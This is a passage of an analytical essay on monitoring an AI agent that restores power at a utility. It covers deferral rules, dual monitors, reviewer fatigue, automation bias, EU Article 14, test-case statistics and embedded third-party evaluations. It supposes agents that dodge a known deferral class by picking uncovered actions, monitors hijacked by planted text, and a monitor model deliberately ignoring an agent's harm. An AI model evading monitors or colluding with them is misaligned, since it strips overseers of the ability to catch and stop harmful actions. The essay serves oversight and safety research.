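Handing over a fixed class of actions does best when the monitor works normally, and it still stops nine in ten harmful actions when somebody has hijacked the monitor. But, as with the rules on data flow, an agent that knows the class can evade it by choosing an action outside it, so the engineers should look at the worst action they have left out. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests sorting actions by risk much as Doshi and colleagues do.

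How actions are assigned to the class also matters. Claude Code has a category of actions, including sending a user's secrets to an outside address, that its reviewing model is designed never to approve. The model decides which actions belong to that category, so the rule doesn't stop an action that the model fails to recognize. At the utility, the control software can detect, without a model, that a command opens a switch.

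Selecting 5% of actions at random is a poor way to stop a single harmful action, since it misses 95% of them. But the agent can't learn to avoid selection if it can't read the draw. An agent that needs 14 harmful actions to reach its goal has a 51% chance that at least one of them goes to the trusted system. The utility could therefore add a small random sample of actions from outside the fixed class, since an agent that knows the rule would choose harmful actions that the class doesn't cover.

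Handing over an action when the two monitors disagree requires the fewest reviews for the protection it gives. It works especially well if somebody hijacks one monitor, as long as the other isn't compromised too. If both read the same planted text, both may approve the action, and there would be no disagreement to trigger a handoff. Using this rule for actions outside the fixed class would cut misses to about 0.002 a day, or one every 480 days.

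### The trusted system's own mistakes

The trusted system will not be perfect. If it wrongly approves a share e of the harmful actions it receives, and decides on them alone, the total that gets through each day is

0.005 + 0.9e

At an e of 1%, one harmful action gets through every 71 days. At 5%, the trusted system is no better than the monitor it replaced. At 10%, the rate the engineers had when the utility added its rollback, one gets through every 11 days, almost twice as often as with the monitor alone.

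The remedy is to keep the monitor running on the handed-over actions and refuse any action that either the monitor or the reviewer objects to. If their errors are independent, the total is 0.005 + 0.9 × 0.05 × e harmful actions a day, which at an e of 10% is one every 105 days. Even a mediocre reviewer then helps, and it helps more when somebody has hijacked the monitor, because the daily total is then 0.19 harmful actions instead of 1.

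### Weaker work, longer waits and tired reviewers

If a trusted model takes over the work itself, the utility will often get worse results. An older model might restore power in a safe order but take hours longer. The utility can avoid this by handing over only the decision to approve or refuse an action, but the trusted model still has to understand what it is approving.

Deferral to a person also causes delays. An engineer who takes three minutes per action can check 20 an hour, but a class of 500 actions a day produces about 21 an hour, so a single engineer working around the clock would fall further behind every day. The utility would do better to have a program, such as the grid calculation described above, check the switching commands first. If the program could clear nine in ten of them, the engineer would have 50 left to check each day, which would take two and a half hours.

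More review can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a set number of cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a floor of 20%. Turan used an AI model to score 125 deliberately difficult agent actions and varied how many went to the simulated reviewer. With a capacity of 25 cases, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. Because the reviewer's fatigue is an assumption, the model shows that reviewing only some actions could plausibly be safest, but not what share is best. The model also overstates the reviewer's early accuracy, since real people make mistakes even when fresh.

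Operators can save people's attention by asking them to make fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask people to approve a plan instead of every step. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Many of the rejected plans were probably unwelcome rather than dangerous, but the users had evidently read them. But a plan can't include what the agent decides later, so the utility would still need to hand over the switching commands one by one.

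### Automation bias

People who review an AI system's decisions tend to accept its suggestions and discount evidence against them, a tendency called automation bias. It affects a handover whenever the engineer can see what the agent or the monitor recommends. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. An engineer who approves an unsafe switching command because the monitor gave it a score of 3 makes an error of omission, and the handover fails to catch the monitor's mistake.

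The effect can be large even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. According to the review, the figures don't carry over directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

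The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. An engineer faces the same kind of extra effort when approving an action takes one click but refusing it requires a written justification.

*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all used experts on tasks from their own field. People who care about the result may therefore do better than the average suggests, which is encouraging for the utility, although the radiologists show that expertise alone isn't enough.

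*Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The utility could show an engineer the command and the state of the grid, record their verdict, and only then reveal the monitor's score and the agent's explanation. Explanations can increase over-reliance unless checking the answer is much easier than working it out.

The engineer also needs to see what an action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. A tired engineer asked to approve "Open switch 14" should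 also be told if it would cut a hospital's only power supply.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some operators to plan for this. Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt the system "in a safe state" with a button or similar procedure. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

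The article does not require a person to approve each action, and it scales the measures to the system's risks and autonomy. Under its wording on safe states, a stop button for the agent that restores power complies only if the engineers have worked out which half-finished states of the grid are safe to stop in. Similarly, the designers of a Simplex switch must know which states their simple controller can recover from.

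The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the check disproportionate. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the two people may work for the same organization and that one may be the person operating the system.

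This is a fixed class of decisions that always goes to people, whatever confidence the system reports. How much the second person helps depends on how independent the two people's errors are. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, both will wrongly confirm the same match in 1% of cases when their errors are independent, but in about 4.5% when their errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's AI judges. Two people who compare the same blurred photographs, after the same system has reported a match, are unlikely to make independent errors. The requirement to verify "separately" helps, at least if neither person knows the other's answer.

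None of this applies yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were due on August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 14 is in the second. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in fields such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws. Only certain uses within those fields count as high-risk, so the utility would have to check whether its agent's use is one of them.

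## What evidence would show that the monitoring can be relied on?

The miss rates and correlations used so far are assumptions, and the utility would have to measure them before relying on its monitors. It could run the monitors on actions it knows to be harmful and count how many get past every monitor. Such a test can establish a fairly low miss rate but not an extremely low one, and its value depends on how closely the test actions resemble the harm an agent might attempt.

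### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose the engineers want to show that their two monitors both miss fewer than 0.1% of harmful actions, or one every 1,000 days. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance that n independent test cases produce no joint miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The engineers therefore need about 3,000 harmful test cases with no joint misses. If they find one joint miss, they need about 4,700 cases, and if they find two, about 6,300.

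A pair of monitors that only just meets the target, with a true joint-miss rate of exactly 0.1%, has a 5% chance of passing this test by getting through 3,000 cases without a joint miss. To have an even chance, its true rate must be about 0.023%. A weak pair can be detected with far fewer cases. If the monitors' errors are as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, 300 cases should produce about six joint misses, compared with fewer than one if the errors are independent.

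The cases also have to be independent. If the engineers write 30 harmful scripts and reword each one 100 times, and the monitors treat every version of a script alike, the test has only 30 independent cases and the upper bound is about 10%.

The utility has to construct its test cases because live traffic contains too few harmful actions. At one a day, collecting 3,000 would take more than eight years. Engineers are also unlikely to find misses by checking a random sample of the actions a monitor passed. In the original example, the single monitor passed 989,906 actions, five of which were harmful. An engineer who spent 50 hours checking 1,000 of the passed actions would have about a 0.5% chance of finding a harmful one.

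### Do the test cases resemble real harm?

The upper bound accounts for chance in which cases were sampled, but not for sampling them from the wrong source. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers generated the attacks. UK AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that constructed cases represent the harm an agent would do in use.

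OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system (red-teaming). Recorded incidents are realistic but include only the ones somebody noticed. Simulated attacks can cover harm that has never happened, though the people who design them may imagine that harm wrongly. The utility could combine the two by basing some tests on real operating errors on its own grid and asking people outside the monitoring team to invent the others.

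Even a realistic test can't put an upper limit on how often the monitors will fail against an agent that exploits their gaps. Suppose the monitors always miss a kind of action that makes up one in 3,000 of the cases the engineers might draw. There is a 37% chance that a test of 3,000 cases contains no example of it, and an agent that knows about the gap can use it every time. Red-teaming is better suited to this problem because red-teamers look for the worst case instead of the average. But when they find nothing, the engineers learn only that those people couldn't find a gap in the time they had.

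### Why very high reliability is beyond testing

Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made this argument at NASA about software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would fail about once every ten billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

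Testers might instead fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this way from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six versions. By their estimate, its programmers would have to remove 17 faults to reach the required reliability. Removing the last one alone would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years if the tests ran 1,000 times faster than normal use.

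Redundancy doesn't solve the testing problem, because testers can't establish by experiment that different versions of a program fail independently. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are independent, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance that a majority vote fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about 1%. To establish independence, testers would have to show that every pair's joint failure rate is below one in a billion, the limit for the whole system, and that takes as long as testing the system directly.

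A similar problem arises for the utility if it wants no more than one miss in 1,000 years. At one harmful action a day, that means missing no more than one harmful action in 365,000, and showing this directly takes about 1.1 million harmful test cases. Two independent monitors could meet the target if each missed about one action in 600, which the engineers could show with about 1,800 cases per monitor. The assumption of independence would then take the place of more than a million tests, and it would have to be almost exactly true. If only 1% of each monitor's misses were shared with the other (a beta factor of 0.01), the interval between misses would fall from 1,000 years to about 140.

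Engineers can credibly claim a miss rate of 0.1% for a set of monitors if they tested the set together. If a supplier claims one miss in a million, the engineers should ask how many harmful cases the supplier ran, because the figure very probably comes from multiplying the monitors' separate miss rates.

### What developers' published figures leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, already publish some test results, but *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concluded that outsiders could not use those results to judge the companies' monitoring. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged constructed attacks but not how often those attacks reached a human reviewer, which can differ because later filters can discard a flag. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript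 that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of constructed attacks, the filters discard a fifth of those flags, and human reviewers recognize 90% of the attacks they receive. The company could truthfully publish the 95% figure, although the whole system catches about 68% of the attacks (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90). GovAI therefore recommends that companies report the share of attacks that reach human review and the share that reviewers then escalate.

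### Apollo Research's proposal

An outsider could find out more by working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements in which independent evaluators get much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One member of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Finding them took little effort, which is a strong argument for outside testing.

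In November 2026 monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed how such evaluators should examine monitoring. Their proposal follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. The proposal contains six claims about detection, beginning with coverage, capability and trust.

The coverage claim is that monitors run everywhere the developer uses its models internally. To check it, an evaluator needs a second record, such as a list of all jobs running on the company's computers, because a monitor's own logs contain only what the monitor received. The evaluator can then look for agents that appear in the second record but not in the logs.

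The capability claim is that monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which a model runs on the developer's computers outside the developer's control. Evidence for this would come from tests like those described above, preferably with cases the evaluators wrote themselves, because a team that builds a monitor is likely to test it on the attacks it had in mind while building it.

The claim that the monitors are trusted is the hardest to support. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about any advanced model: that training did not reward subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt. A developer that uses such a model as a monitor would need to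 defend all four claims about it. But the evidence that the model never attempted subversion in internal use comes largely from monitoring, so the argument risks becoming circular.

A month without alarms is much weaker evidence that an agent has behaved safely if the monitor might be deliberately ignoring the agent's harmful actions. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that their agent attempted one harmful action this month, and the monitor has raised no alarm. If the monitor catches 95% of harmful actions, the lack of alarms lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If there is also a 50% chance that the monitor is deliberately ignoring the agent's harmful actions, the lack of alarms lowers it only to about 5.5%.

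monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out containment, such as sandboxes and the blocking of actions. They ask whether somebody would notice an agent subverting its monitor and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately. An operator like the utility would also need evidence that it could stop the agent in time.

### The pilot at OpenAI

OpenAI has started to give outside evaluators access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They plan to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether it occurs in internal use,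 and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on which Apollo can publish its findings. Apollo will write two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

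METR's work at OpenAI comes closer to testing the monitor directly. METR has taken part in a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, and the two organizations have provisionally agreed on another.

Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the pilot within three weeks. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". In September, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls Apollo's account a mischaracterization. If Meinke is right, the pilot might show whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but it could not test whether monitors cover all of OpenAI's internal agents. Mowshowitz had already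 judged the terms a real step forward that fell short of Altman's promise.

### A safety case for the utility's monitoring

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The utility's case might start from the claim that its two monitors will together miss fewer than 0.1% of harmful actions over the next year. To support it, the engineers would have to defend every link in this chain:

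| Link | Main evidence | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Every action reaches both monitors | The control software's own log of commands | Very little |
| The monitors rarely miss the same test case | 3,000 cases with no joint miss | Whether the cases are independent |
| The cases resemble the harm the agent might attempt | Past incidents and red-teaming | Almost everything |
| Neither monitor sides with the agent or obeys what it reads | Tests of each monitor and records of its training | Almost everything |
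| An alarm stops the action in time | Drills | Whether engineers do as well in a real emergency |
| Nothing important has changed since the tests | A record of versions and settings | Which changes are important |

More testing strengthens only some of these links. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident in the joint miss rate they measured, 80% confident that the cases were realistic, and 90% confident that neither monitor was compromised. If these doubts are independent and the other links are certain, they can be about 68% confident in the whole argument. Ten times as many test cases could raise that to 72% at most. The engineers would gain more by paying outsiders to challenge the choice of cases.

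A safety case is fragile if it relies on absolute claims, such as that a developer's model has never attempted subversion in internal use. A single incident would disprove that claim, and no number of uneventful actions could prove it. Evidence can support a claim about the rate of attempts, though such a claim is less reassuring. If a monitor that catches every attempt flags none in a million independent actions, the upper bound on the rate is three attempts per million actions, at 95% confidence. If the monitor catches only half of all attempts, the bound is six per million.

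The case should also name the worst action that the permissions and data rules allow, because that determines whether a joint miss rate of 0.1% is acceptable.

### What to track after deployment

A safety case describes the system as it was when tested, and parts of the case can go out of date within days. GovAI wants developers to report the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, because an overall figure can hide an important gap. If the utility monitors 99.9% of actions, the ten it misses each day matter far more if they are switching commands than if they are meter readings.

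An average is also not enough to measure delay. If 95% of verdicts arrive almost at once and 5% take an hour, the average is three minutes, even though no verdict takes close to that long. The utility should record how many actions ran before their verdict arrived. The same count is useful during outages, because an hour without a monitor is far more dangerous during a storm than on a quiet night.

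Joint misses are the hardest to track because when every monitor misses a harmful action, nobody knows about it until the harm appears. The engineers could mix ten imitation harmful commands into the monitors' work each day, all addressed to a simulated switch. If the joint miss rate rose from 0.25% to 2%, they would see a joint miss about every five days instead of every 40. The monitors must not be able to recognize the imitations, or the results will look better than they should.

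At ten cases a day, the utility would collect 3,000 in 300 days. If it upgrades the agent every two months, it gets only 600 cases for each version, enough to show a joint miss rate below 0.5% but not below 0.1%. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate and noted that a changing one would require even more testing. An operator that wants strong evidence must therefore either run many more test cases before each upgrade or upgrade less often.

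A new monitor, threshold or set of instructions can also invalidate old results. The utility could rerun a fixed set of cases after every change to see whether detection had worsened, and add new cases so that nobody tunes the monitors to the old ones. Taylor and colleagues similarly test leading models before release to track the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor. For the same reason, Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and investigate any serious incident or major change.

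### What SB 53 requires and what outsiders can't check

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks that address catastrophic risk, including loss of control, according to Carlucci and colleagues. The law also requires assessments of catastrophic risk and quarterly summaries. But in their composite of public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named as responsible for the assessments, the summaries or incident reporting. They also consider the law's account of loss of control too incomplete to guide consistent oversight.

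A framework can describe a monitoring system at length and leave out how often it fails. Outsiders can't tell from public documents which kinds of code the monitors skip, whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of code agents write, or who decides what a sandbox should forbid. Carlucci and colleagues list each of these as something developers should disclose.

Illinois goes further in one respect. Charnock and colleagues report that its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. But a company could comply fully with a framework that doesn't commit it to a particular miss rate.

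### Can disclosure make monitoring less safe?

Developers can reasonably object to publishing everything. An attacker could exploit a published blind spot, and an agent might learn about it from its training data or by finding the report online. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators on site may come across trade secrets, and that developers fear embarrassment or lawsuits over what the evaluators find.

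An attacker gains little from learning that a company ran 3,000 test cases, monitors 99.9% of its traffic and delivers most verdicts within a second. The missed cases, the exact thresholds and the list of unmonitored computers are far more useful, but they are also what a skeptical expert would most want to see.

The usual answer is to give the full data to a designated auditor and a summary to the public. Regulators already inspect nuclear plants and banks on site. For AI developers, Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting the evaluators, supervising their work, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before they join a competitor. The developer could redact sensitive details from the public report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether a redaction affected the conclusions.

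Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a partial version of this. Transluce will publish a report after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions, and the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if OpenAI relies on them as agents or monitors. Transluce describes the committee as an independent oversight body, but it belongs to the organization under review. Charnock and colleagues would eventually send serious unresolved problems to a government body.

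Under this arrangement, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, so the evidence must also show that the auditor is independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that no developer owns or governs, that do no other significant business with the developer, and whose pay does not depend on their findings. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements. A single auditor could overlook the same problem year after year, and several auditors might too if they all relied on the developer's own logs. At least one of them should therefore be able to collect evidence directly from the developer's systems.
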